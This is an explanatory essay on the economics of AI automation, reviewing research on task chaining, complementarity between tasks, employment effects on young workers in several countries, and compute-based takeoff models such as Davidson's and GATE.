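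Tasks done with AI tend to be next to each other. Unbroken runs of them average 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than when the order is random. A task is about 11 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task just before it does, and the same holds for the task just after. The difference shrinks to between 4 and 6 points in comparisons within similar occupations or between similar tasks. With those controls, tasks two positions away make no clear difference.

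The evidence that scattered tasks discourage the use of AI is weaker. The business processes with more scattered exposed steps used AI for fewer steps, but the researchers had to infer each step's AI use from the most similar O\*NET task, and only 4 percent of the steps counted as done with AI. They found no clear effect in the occupations. The February version by Demirer and colleagues had reported one, but it measured scatter over a broader set of exposed tasks than it controlled for, so the scatter measure probably picked up part of the effect of exposure itself.

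These data don't show whether AI passed its work from one step to the next without a person checking it. Two neighboring tasks count as a run even if a person reviewed the result of each. Neighboring tasks may also share features that the controls miss, such as using the same documents. The results fit the chaining model, but they would also fit if people used AI for one task at a time. They can't test the long-run part of the model, because firms have had too little time to redesign jobs.

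### When quality multiplies

Success rates multiply along a chain, as in Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring job, one bad step can spoil the whole product. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a cook who follows only most of the steps in a recipe.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. The product's value depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism.

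Suppose a worker divides nine hours equally among three tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the output is the three qualities multiplied together. The output is then worth 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If a machine does one task at a quality of 3, the worker can spend 4.5 hours on each of the other two, and the output is worth 3 × 4.5 × 4.5, or about 61, more than twice as much. Even a machine with a quality of 2 would raise the value to about 41. On an exposure score, a third of the job would count as lost, although the worker's output is now worth more.

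Each automated task also makes the worker harder to replace at the remaining ones. The first machine improves the product if its quality is above 1.33. The worker then does the remaining tasks at a quality of 4.5, so a second machine needs a quality above 2.25. The worker would do the last task at a quality of 9, and a machine would have to exceed that to improve the product. A firm might still accept a worse machine for the last task, because replacing the worker completely would save the whole wage.

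Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate how many workers AI displaces when tasks are complements, and that labor income can rise while automation is partial. They also find that firms may need to automate several tasks at once, even if machines improve smoothly. Using their account therefore raises forecasts of wages and product quality, as long as people still do some essential tasks.

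The effect on workers of automating part of a job depends on how much their extra attention to the remaining tasks is worth. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that if AI did 90 percent of a job, everyone would do the remaining 10 percent. Gans replies that a lawyer freed from reviewing documents might do better work and attract more clients, or firms might need fewer lawyers. A legal strategy probably doesn't become ten times better when a lawyer spends ten times as long on it. Once extra time stops improving the work much, clients would have to want much more legal work for all the lawyers to keep their jobs.

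Automating one task can also make people worse at their remaining tasks. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, models jobs in which doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. For instance, a lawyer who never reads the documents may understand the case less well. Workers in the model therefore keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, and automating the first few adds little or no output. Automating the rest of a group of related tasks adds more. A forecast that assigns each task a separate saving would overestimate the gains at first and could underestimate them later.

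### Messy jobs

The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu give other reasons why AI can do many of the tasks in a job without replacing the worker. Garicano summarizes their forthcoming book, *Messy Jobs*, in the Silicon Continent blog post *The task is not the job*. He calls a job a weak bundle if a firm can cheaply separate the tasks AI can do from the rest, and a strong bundle if it can't. Booking flights was easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's work, and most travel agent jobs disappeared. The job of an accountant who interprets tax law for a client and signs the audit is a strong bundle, even though software can fill in the spreadsheets.

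Several things make a bundle of tasks strong. Firms often can't tell in advance which requests will be difficult. Wu studied a customer service company in Hangzhou that had used a specialized AI model for two years. The company still needed people to recognize what customers left unsaid and to prevent embarrassing disputes, and a manager there thought that switching constantly between AI and people would cost too much. Doing some tasks also makes a worker better at others, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient. When a person and an AI produce something together, it can be hard to tell which one caused a mistake, so clients and regulators want a person to be accountable for it.

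Garicano adds that managers do more than process information. If an electrician and a plumber need the same wall on the same day, and their contracts don't cover it, someone has to decide who waits. People accept such decisions more readily from someone who can be sued, fired or blamed.

This argument lowers forecasts of job losses and early productivity gains, but it assumes AI will remain unable to take on a job's context and responsibility along with its tasks. Inefficient hand-offs between AI and people protect a worker only while the job includes something AI can't do. If AI could handle both the difficult and the routine customers in Hangzhou, that inefficiency would become a reason to remove people from the job entirely. A strong bundle may therefore delay automation and then make it sudden, as in the example with two jobs.

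Responsibility is a stronger protection because it doesn't depend on what AI can do. Garicano concedes that AI could in principle acquire the necessary standing, but points out that licensing, company registries and the courts took centuries to develop. But AI may not need its own standing, because companies already answer for faults in their products, and one accountant could sign for work that once took ten people. The need to hold someone responsible guarantees some human jobs, but Garicano doesn't estimate how many.

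### The electrification of factories

Redesign can take decades even when the technology already works. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David, gives the standard example. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half only around 1920.

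Early adopters of electric power who kept the central drive shaft gained little beyond some savings on fuel. Separate motors let owners rearrange their machines, build lighter, single-story factories, and stop one machine without stopping the others. David estimates that the spread of these motors statistically accounts for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s. A forecaster in 1900 who measured the fuel savings in existing factories would have missed most of these gains.

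Owners waited largely because their old buildings and shafts still worked. Fast-growing industries, which were building new factories anyway, changed first. Electricity also became cheaper in the 1910s, so the need for redesign explains only part of the delay.

Firms in the chaining model face no such obstacle, and they reorganize at no cost as soon as it is profitable. Demirer and colleagues present the model as an explanation of the productivity J-curve, in which a new technology brings little at first and much more later. The model explains why gains can be delayed until AI is good enough. It doesn't explain why productivity falls at first in the usual version of the J-curve, where firms spend time and money on reorganizing, because costs in the model never rise when AI improves. Adding the cost of reorganizing would reduce the early gains further and delay the later ones.

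Offices can probably change faster than factories did, since a new way of handling documents doesn't require a new building. But firms still have to work out which arrangement is better, and workers have to learn new jobs. Demirer and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2026), who gave startups the same AI tools and training but taught only some founders how to reorganize production around the tools. The results fit the older finding that information technology benefits firms mainly when they also change how they work. If AI follows the pattern of electricity, the largest early gains will appear in new firms, which have no existing jobs to redesign.

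## What the evidence on workers shows

Researchers who look for AI's effects in employment data also start from existing jobs. Most compare occupations whose tasks AI could do with those whose tasks it couldn't, and check whether employment in the first group has fallen behind. Forecasters use these studies to estimate how many tasks AI affects and how easily workers change jobs.

### Exposure scores

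An exposure study usually starts with O\*NET's list of tasks for each occupation. People or a language model then rate each task. In the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which Acemoglu also used, a task gets one point if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, half a point if the model would need extra software to do so, and zero otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks. For example, an occupation with 20 tasks, of which six get one point and eight get half a point, scores (6 + 4) ÷ 20 = 0.5. Researchers then rank occupations by score, divide them into groups and follow employment in each group.

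The score doesn't measure whether anyone uses AI or whether AI helps or harms workers. If AI takes over the easy half of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise, so pay may rise while fewer people qualify. If it takes over the hard half, more people can do the job and pay may fall. Both jobs would score 0.5, so a study that averages them could find almost no effect on pay even though AI had changed both a great deal.

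Studies that score occupations by their exposure to AI also assume that each occupation's task list is fixed. Suppose a support agent used to spend half the day resetting passwords, and AI now does that while the agent settles disputes. The agent's job title, task list and exposure score stay the same. If the company keeps the same number of agents, a study that counts jobs by occupation finds no effect, although half of each agent's day has changed. If the company gives the agents a new title that belongs to another occupation, the study finds job losses among support agents, although nobody has left.

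Measures of actual use solve only part of this problem. The Anthropic Economic Index counts how many conversations with Claude concern each O\*NET task, and Anthropic publishes new counts every few months. But the index uses the same task list, so work that isn't on the list has no category of its own. Outdated lists also put some occupations in the wrong group. If these errors are random, they make the measured difference between groups too small. The errors could bias it in either direction if the occupations whose content changes fastest are also growing or shrinking for other reasons.

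### Young workers in American payrolls

The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a firm that runs payrolls for other firms. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The study divides occupations into fifths using the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues.

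There was no sign of mass job losses in the sample. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110, on an index that started at 100). The shortfall had been 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. In customer service, for example, employment fell among young workers and held steady or grew among older ones, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

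The 19 percent figure overstates AI's effect if AI moved young people from exposed occupations into the others, because the move would lower employment in one group and raise it in the other. Total employment of young workers in the sample fell by only 1.9 percent. If it would have fallen by that much without AI, equally in both groups, and AI only changed which jobs young people took, then AI reduced employment in the exposed occupations by about 9 percent.

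The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. Workers of all ages have left their jobs less often since 2022, and among the young this decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Most job-search models instead assume that AI displaces workers, who then look for other jobs. Many of the people affected here were never hired, so a forecaster who watches layoffs would miss them.

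Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base salaries hardly changed, with little difference between more and less exposed occupations. However, their data leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

The researchers also separated occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks from those where people mostly use it for augmentation. An increase of one standard deviation in the automation measure was associated with a fall of about 10 percent in the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds, and the association weakened with age. A higher augmentation measure was associated with no such decline for young workers and with a gain of about 2 percent for workers aged 41 to 49. The differences by age may arise because AI replaces book knowledge, which is most of what beginners have, but complements knowledge that comes from experience. The age pattern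 is the best evidence in the paper that AI itself plays a part, because few other explanations would predict it.

### Other explanations for the fall in hiring

Exposed occupations are mostly office jobs for educated people, and many things affected those jobs after 2020. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that blaming AI is a mistake. One alternative explanation is the rise in interest rates, which began in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several alternatives by adding controls. The table gives employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, in percentage points.

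| Control | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Accounting for exposure to interest rates makes little difference to the gap. However, the exposure measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. The gap also persists when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded, so the end of the technology industry's hiring boom doesn't fully explain it.

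Controlling for education matters much more. It halves the gap in one sample and removes more than two-thirds of it in the other, where the remainder is not statistically significant. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason, these smaller estimates are more accurate. But if AI replaces the knowledge that colleges teach, the control removes part of AI's effect. Education is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because among occupations with few graduates, young people's employment also fell in the most exposed ones and grew in the least exposed.

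Economists disagree about whether remote work explains the link between AI exposure and a lower junior share of new hires. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that occupations suited to remote work are largely the ones exposed to AI, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across 683 occupations. According to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, a large increase in either measure, taken alone, predicts a fall of 4 to 5 percentage points in the junior share. When Lambert and Schindler accounted for remote work, the link with AI weakened considerably. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could and still found a link with AI. They suspect the results differ because the data sets do. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings. Because the two measures are so similar, a modest change in the sample can change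 which one appears to explain the fall.

The timing also makes it harder to attribute the fall in young people's employment to AI. Their employment in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, and that reversal was complete by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The remaining 17 points are harder to explain as a return to normal, which should have stopped at the 2018–2019 level. A slower trend that began before ChatGPT could still account for some of them.

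The biggest reason for doubt is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey (95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 1.1), and 13.2 points in the ADP data. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and few in the sample have fewer than ten employees, so the panel leaves out most new businesses, which can organize work around AI from the start. If those businesses hire the young people whom older firms turn away, the ADP figures overstate the problem. However, early research suggests that AI startups employ fewer and more senior people, which would be evidence against this explanation.

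### France, Canada and Denmark

A French study found a similar pattern in hiring. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for France's central bank, reports that since late 2022 permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) put the fall at 28 percent in office jobs, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

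However, fewer contracts ended as well, and total employment at firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. Hiring can fall without reducing headcount. If a firm with 1,000 employees used to hire and lose 150 people a year, and now hires and loses 110, it still has 1,000 employees. But it has 40 fewer openings a year, and most of that loss falls on people who don't yet have a job. Total employment is therefore a poor early indicator of how AI affects newcomers. A slow labor market would produce the same pattern without AI, so the evidence that AI plays a role comes from differences between occupations.

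In Canada that difference was harder to find. In November 2026, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI had caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics (2026), in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, adds that hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure. An earlier study from the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. The fall in jobs with little exposure shows how far youth hiring can drop without AI, though it doesn't rule out an additional effect from AI.

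In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. This let them study people who used chatbots, not just people whose jobs scored highly on exposure. The effects on pay and hours were smaller than 1 percent, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues contrast with the fall in demand for beginners in the United States. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so they cover chatbots but not the AI agents that came later. Comparing users with non-users can also mislead, because if a firm that adopts AI takes business from one that doesn't, the workers who lose out may be those who never used it.

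### Where displaced workers go

Most growth models let workers who lose a task move freely to another one. How realistic this is depends partly on how often people change occupations. Korinek and colleagues divide the economy into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and everything else. Among unemployed Americans who found work, 19 percent of those from cognitive occupations moved to the other group, and 11 percent of those from other occupations moved into cognitive ones. This much movement in ordinary times seems reassuring.

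But the two flows largely offset each other. If 110,000 job-finders came from cognitive work and 190,000 from other work, about 21,000 people would move in each direction, and neither group would shrink. Many people could switch between the two kinds of work even if large one-way moves have been rare.

The figures also leave out everyone who didn't find a job. The people who switched were probably those best able to, such as an office clerk who used to drive a truck. The other 81 percent found cognitive work again. If AI reduced the number of cognitive jobs, many of them would have to switch too, including people who had spent their whole careers in one field.

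They would also compete with each other. Job-search models represent this with a matching function, a formula for the number of hires. A simple version of the one Korinek and colleagues use is

$$\text{hires}=\frac{u\,v}{u+v}$$

where u is the number of people looking for work and v is the number of vacancies. With 100 job seekers and 100 vacancies, there are 50 hires, so each person has an even chance. If the number of job seekers triples and vacancies stay the same, there are 75 hires, and the chance falls to one in four. Nobody has become less capable or less willing to move. A switching rate that researchers measured while few people were looking would therefore be too optimistic for a time when many are.

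People usually move to jobs that resemble their old ones, and AI tends to affect similar jobs together. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that workers in an occupation closely connected to highly exposed ones may therefore be worse off than its own exposure score suggests. The Bank of Canada has found early signs of difficulty. Unemployed people from highly exposed occupations were having more trouble finding work, though workers in those occupations lost their jobs about as often as others.

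Changing occupations could become easier than it has been if AI made the economy much richer, because employers outside cognitive work would have more vacancies and a reason to pay for training. Few people switch from accounting to plumbing today, partly because they have little reason to. We therefore can't use ordinary switching rates to predict how many would switch if accounting jobs disappeared and plumbers' wages rose sharply.

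### What employment data can estimate

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff review, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) describe AI's effects on workers across the United States so far as "small and somewhat mixed". They see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and expect that most of the transition is still to come.

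Small effects could mean that AI is economically weak or that a large change has only begun. Suppose AI did 0.5 percent of cognitive work in 2024, and its share then either grows by half a percentage point a year or doubles every year. By 2026 the shares would be 1.5 and 2 percent, a difference no employment survey could detect. By 2030 they would be 3.5 and 32 percent. The three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues also diverge almost entirely after 2027. So today's data are weak evidence against even the extreme scenario.

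Adoption is no longer the obvious obstacle. Genre and Parpais, using a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms, report that about two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI in early 2026. These firms used it mainly in support functions and expected only a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. American firms mostly use AI lightly or not at all. If the effects were still this small after several years of intensive use, that would be much stronger evidence against the forecasts of rapid change.

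Employment data also mix two things that forecasters need separately. Suppose AI makes the workers in an occupation more productive, wages stay the same, and competition passes the savings on to customers. Then

$$\Delta\log L=(\eta-1)\,\Delta\log A$$

where L is employment in the occupation, A is output per worker, and η (eta) is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Higher productivity reduces the number of workers needed for the old level of sales, but lower prices increase sales. If eta is 0.5, a productivity gain of 10 percent reduces employment by about 5 percent. If eta is 0.88, it takes a gain of 50 percent to produce the same fall. At exactly 1, employment stays the same however good the AI is.

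For a task with a small share of spending, eta is close to sigma, so we can't work out either sigma or the productivity gain from employment figures alone. Data on output would help to separate them. For example, the French statistics office finds that employment in computer programming has fallen for two years while value added has been rising in both France and the United States (Insee, 2026). A simple fall in demand for software is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the data suggest a real gain in productivity, with an elasticity below one. But this evidence covers one industry over two years, and the estimate would apply only to changes of about that size.

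Studies of workers are better at measuring things that happen within a few years and differ between people. They can show how many firms use AI, whether firms adjust through hiring or layoffs, and how often people change occupations in ordinary times. In the American payroll data, base pay barely changed while young people's employment fell, as expected if firms are slow to change pay. But the same pattern could appear if AI raises wages in some exposed jobs and lowers them in others, so it only weakly supports a model with rigid wages.

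Comparisons between occupations can't measure effects that are the same in every occupation. If AI makes the whole country richer and everyone buys more, employment may rise equally in exposed and unexposed jobs, and the comparison will miss the increase. For the same reason, these comparisons can't be used to estimate the capital supply elasticity, the percentage by which the capital stock rises when its rental price rises by 1 percent. They can't be used to estimate the reinstatement ratio either, because the task lists used to calculate exposure scores omit new tasks, and new tasks take years to show up in counts of new job titles.

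The cheapest improvement would be to survey people with the same job title every year about how they spend their time. Researchers could then see AI changing a job before it changed the number of people who hold it.

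## From computing power to automated work in takeoff models

Compute-based takeoff models use effective compute, rather than employment data, to forecast what AI will be able to do. Employment data can't yet show whether a large change has begun. Effective compute grows with investment in chips and with better algorithms. A fixed function converts it into the share of tasks AI can do, and part of the extra output from automation goes toward buying more chips.

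There is good evidence that more computing produces better AI. Test performance follows simple functions of training compute, and *GATE* cites studies in which the compute needed for a given score halved every 9 to 16 months as algorithms improved. But test scores don't measure how much of the economy's work AI can do. The function that takeoff models use to convert effective compute into automated tasks is mostly guesswork, and their forecasts depend heavily on it.

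### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, developed this design for Open Philanthropy. He built on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy. Davidson also asked how long the transition would last. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means firms could profitably fit AI into their work within a year if they made this a priority.

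Davidson's best guess was that, with the algorithms of 2020, it would take 10³⁶ arithmetic operations to train an AI that can do every cognitive task, and 10³² to train one that can do a fifth of them. Effective compute therefore has to grow ten-thousandfold during takeoff. For the largest training run, it is

$$\text{effective compute}=\text{software quality}\times\text{operations per dollar}\times\text{dollars spent}$$

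Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for a ten-thousandfold gap is weak. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two jumps of that size might take AI from doing a fifth of tasks to doing all of them, which would make the gap about 90,000-fold. Extrapolating from the link between brain size and intelligence gives a gap of about 100-fold. Davidson considered anything from tenfold to 100-millionfold plausible.

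In a simple version of the model, where human investment alone drives progress, effective compute grows about threefold a year and takeoff lasts eight years. Modeling investment more carefully lengthens takeoff to 12 years. Takeoff shortens to five years once the model includes AI doing part of the work in the economy and in research on chips and algorithms. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with different parameter values. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and the middle 80 percent lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

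He also varied the training requirement and the gap together.

| Operations needed to train AI for all cognitive tasks | Gap between 20% and 100% of tasks | Year AI could automate all cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 1,000-fold | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 10,000-fold | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 1,000,000-fold | 2050 |

Making the requirement a million times larger delays full automation by only 12 years, partly because the gap widens too. For a given requirement, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but full automation earlier, since AI that can do a fifth of tasks arrives sooner and speeds up later progress. When Davidson let AI make up for a smaller training run by running longer on each problem, full automation came about five years earlier.

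Davidson's model uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.67. At that value, if AI did half of all tasks, output would rise to between two and eight times its old level, depending on how many AI systems did the work. At Jones and Tonetti's sigma of 0.3, it would rise to at most 2.7 times. Yet when Davidson ranked the parameters by their effect on takeoff speed, the training requirement and the gap came first, and the parameter for how much unautomated tasks hold back research came only sixth.

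Sigma matters so little here because Davidson measures takeoff by what AI could do, not by its effect on GDP. A bottleneck in production slows takeoff only by reducing the money and research that go into the next training run. Davidson guessed that if an unlimited supply of AI did all cognitive work while the stock of machines and buildings stayed the same, GDP would rise about sixfold. His short median takeoff is therefore not a forecast that the economy will be transformed in three years.

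### How GATE works

In Davidson's model, AI spending rises along a preset path once AI can do about 6 percent of tasks. In *GATE*, which has three modules, a planner who knows how AI will develop divides the world's output between consumption and investment.

The first part of the model converts investment into effective compute. The planner can buy chips or pay for research on better chips and algorithms. A better algorithm gets more out of every chip in use, but a better chip design improves only new chips. At first, the efficiency of algorithms grows by 70 percent a year and that of chips by 27.5 percent. Growth slows as efficiency approaches a ceiling, which is 10,000 times the starting level for algorithms and 100,000 times for chips. About 30 percent of the chips in use wear out each year.

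Expanding quickly is expensive. If x is the amount of computing power added per year, as a fraction of the existing stock, the default settings imply

$$\text{cost per unit}=\frac{(1+2x)^4-1}{8x}$$

where a cost of 1 means there are no bottlenecks in supply. Adding half the existing stock per year makes each unit 3.75 times as expensive as it would be without bottlenecks. Adding the whole stock again makes it 10 times as expensive, and adding twice the stock, 39 times.

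The second module converts effective compute, C, into the fraction of tasks AI can do, f. With the default settings, this is

$$f=0.10+0.90\times\frac{\log_{10}C-30.6}{5.9}$$

for C between 10³⁰·⁶ and 10³⁶·⁵ operations. Below that range AI does the 10 percent of tasks that it can do at the start, and above it AI can do everything. Each tenfold increase in effective compute within the range adds about 15 percentage points. Here C also counts the benefit of letting AI think longer, which can be worth up to a 316-fold larger training run. Even with that benefit, the largest training run at the start of 2025 was about 230 times too small for AI to do anything beyond the first 10 percent.

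The upper end of the range comes from Cotra's 2020 report, but *GATE* applies it to the algorithms of 2025. If better algorithms kept halving the computing requirement every 9 to 16 months, it should have fallen by a factor of roughly 13 to 100 in those five years. The default therefore probably requires more computing for full automation than Cotra's estimate implies, although the uncertainty about that estimate is much larger than this difference. *GATE* allows values from 10³³ to 10⁴¹.

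Physical limits could also restrict the size of training runs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) found that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs larger than about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations. In *GATE*, even with algorithms at their maximum efficiency and the longest useful thinking time, an AI that can do every task requires a training run of at least 10³⁰ operations. So the last stage of automation falls in the range where a larger budget may no longer buy a larger training run.

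The second module also determines how many digital workers there are for each task. Matching one person takes 10¹⁵ operations a year on the easiest task and 10²⁴ on the hardest. The model starts with 10²⁸ operations a year for running AI systems. If all of them went to a single task, they would supply about 300 million digital workers for a task halfway up the scale, but only 10,000 for the hardest. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the current buildout could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, but how much those agents can produce depends on which tasks they are good enough to do.

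The third module converts this work into output. It combines the tasks with an elasticity of substitution (sigma) of about 0.61 and adds ordinary capital, which has a 35 percent share. The value of sigma comes from studies of substitution between capital and labor. By Jones and Tonetti's argument, these studies give an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks, so the default may be too high. Total factor productivity stays constant, and growth comes from accumulating digital workers and capital.

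The two models hold similar features fixed.

| Feature | Davidson | *GATE* |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute for all tasks | 10³⁶ operations | 10³⁶·⁵ operations |
| Tasks and their weights | Cognitive tasks, weighted by pay in 2020 | One fixed set, including physical work, with equal weights |
| Sigma | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Deployment | No delay | No delay |
| Chip supply | Spending doubles about every three years, faster if GDP growth speeds up | Cost rises with the speed of expansion |
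| Electricity | No separate limit | Only a distant limit on heat |

### Growth of 23 percent in 2027

With its default settings, *GATE* produces world economic growth of 23 percent in 2027. The podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* singled out this figure for criticism, and Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, call it extremely unlikely even though they worked on the model. Epoch AI presents the results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as forecasts. Potlogea and Ho nevertheless draw the general lesson that weak links restrain growth less than they had expected. In the simulations, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI does only 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year when it does 50 to 70 percent.

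To test this, they cut the returns to research, made investors think AI was equally likely to stall at 30 percent of tasks or go on to do all of them, and prevented displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three changes, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI did 40 percent of tasks, and it exceeded 30 percent around full automation.

A simplified version of the third module shows where the early growth comes from. Suppose digital workers are unlimited in every task AI can do, people move freely to the remaining tasks, and the capital stock stays the same. Then output is proportional to

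$$(1-f)^{-0.65/(1-\sigma)}$$

If people can't move, the exponent is multiplied by σ. The table shows annual growth while AI's share of tasks rises from 10 to 30 percent. At the historical pace Jones and Tonetti estimated, 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks a year, that rise would take about 15 years.

| | Over two years | Over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma 0.61, people move freely | 23% | 2.8% |
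| Sigma 0.61, people can't move | 13% | 1.7% |
| Sigma 0.3, people move freely | 12% | 1.6% |
| Sigma 0.3, people can't move | 3.6% | 0.5% |

The first figure matches the default result for 2027, but partly by coincidence, because the full model also adds capital and has a limited number of digital workers. Slowing automation to its historical pace reduces growth more than the combined effect of lowering sigma and preventing people from moving. Weak links therefore look unimportant in *GATE* largely because automation is so fast.

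Potlogea and Ho's three changes leave out deployment, which could slow automation considerably. In both models, firms start using AI about as soon as it is good enough and cheap enough. Davidson expected delays and lengthened his own forecast by roughly 30 percent to allow for them and other obstacles. *On not feeling the AGI*, a commentary on *GATE*, objects that leaving out regulatory, legal and social frictions makes the model least useful for the case where no takeoff occurs. *GATE* mentions regulation among the bottlenecks it omits.

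*GATE* also leaves out robots. It treats an AI without a body as a perfect substitute for people at every task, so enough computing can automate bricklaying as well as bookkeeping. It also sets no limit on training data, which could be especially scarce for physical work. On the other hand, the model leaves out productivity growth outside AI and any general speedup of research by AI. Including these could make long-run growth faster than the model predicts, but it wouldn't make the forecast for 2027 any more believable.

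### A shortage of memory

As of December 2026, AI orders take about half of memory-chip capacity, according to the market research firm IDC. *GATE* includes a cost of expanding quickly, but this figure suggests that the cost curve has the wrong shape. In the model, the cost of adding chips depends only on how fast the stock of AI computing grows. But AI companies can also outbid the makers of phones and computers, which is quicker than spending about two years building a chip factory. If AI already takes half of the memory, though, outbidding every other buyer would only double its supply. Expansion should therefore be cheaper than the model implies while AI can take capacity from other buyers, then more expensive until new factories open.

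The model also treats computing power as a single good. An AI server needs both processors and memory, so if memory is scarce, more processors won't produce many more working servers. This is the weak-link problem again, this time in the supply of computing power rather than between tasks. A forecaster who fits one cost curve to past expansion could miss this problem, because the scarce component may change from one year to the next.

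Electricity could become the next scarce input. *GATE* limits computing only by the heat it produces, and the default ceiling allows for about 100 times as much energy as humanity uses today. Long before computing reached that ceiling, data centers could run short of power plants, grid connections, or politically acceptable sites. The paper lists electricity and chipmaking capacity as limits that a later version should include. Adding them would delay automation, and how much would depend on how fast their supply can grow.

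Better algorithms could make up for some of the missing chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Effective compute per dollar in *GATE* initially improves less than threefold a year, so its algorithms may improve too slowly. However, AI can get cheaper without becoming able to do more tasks. *GATE* uses a single measure, effective compute, for both kinds of progress, and lists this simplification among its limitations. If most of the fall in price comes from making existing abilities cheaper, it increases the number of digital workers much more than the range of tasks they can do.

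### Investment that only goes up

*GATE*'s planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. That is about 65 times the $380 billion that the five largest operators of data centers spent that year on all their buildings and equipment, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, though others invested in AI too. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reported that the AI boom had doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP. That is a large change for a national economy, but investment is still far below what the planner would choose.

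Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They suggest several reasons investors might hold back, including doubts about automation, fear of future taxes and AI companies capturing only part of the benefit. Adding uncertainty and lower returns to research reduces the planner's investment to 15 percent of world output, but most of the gap remains unexplained. They also concede that investors may see a flaw in the model. This is the simpler explanation, because the planner's choice depends on knowing that about $50 trillion a year of human work will eventually be automated, and real investors can only guess at that.

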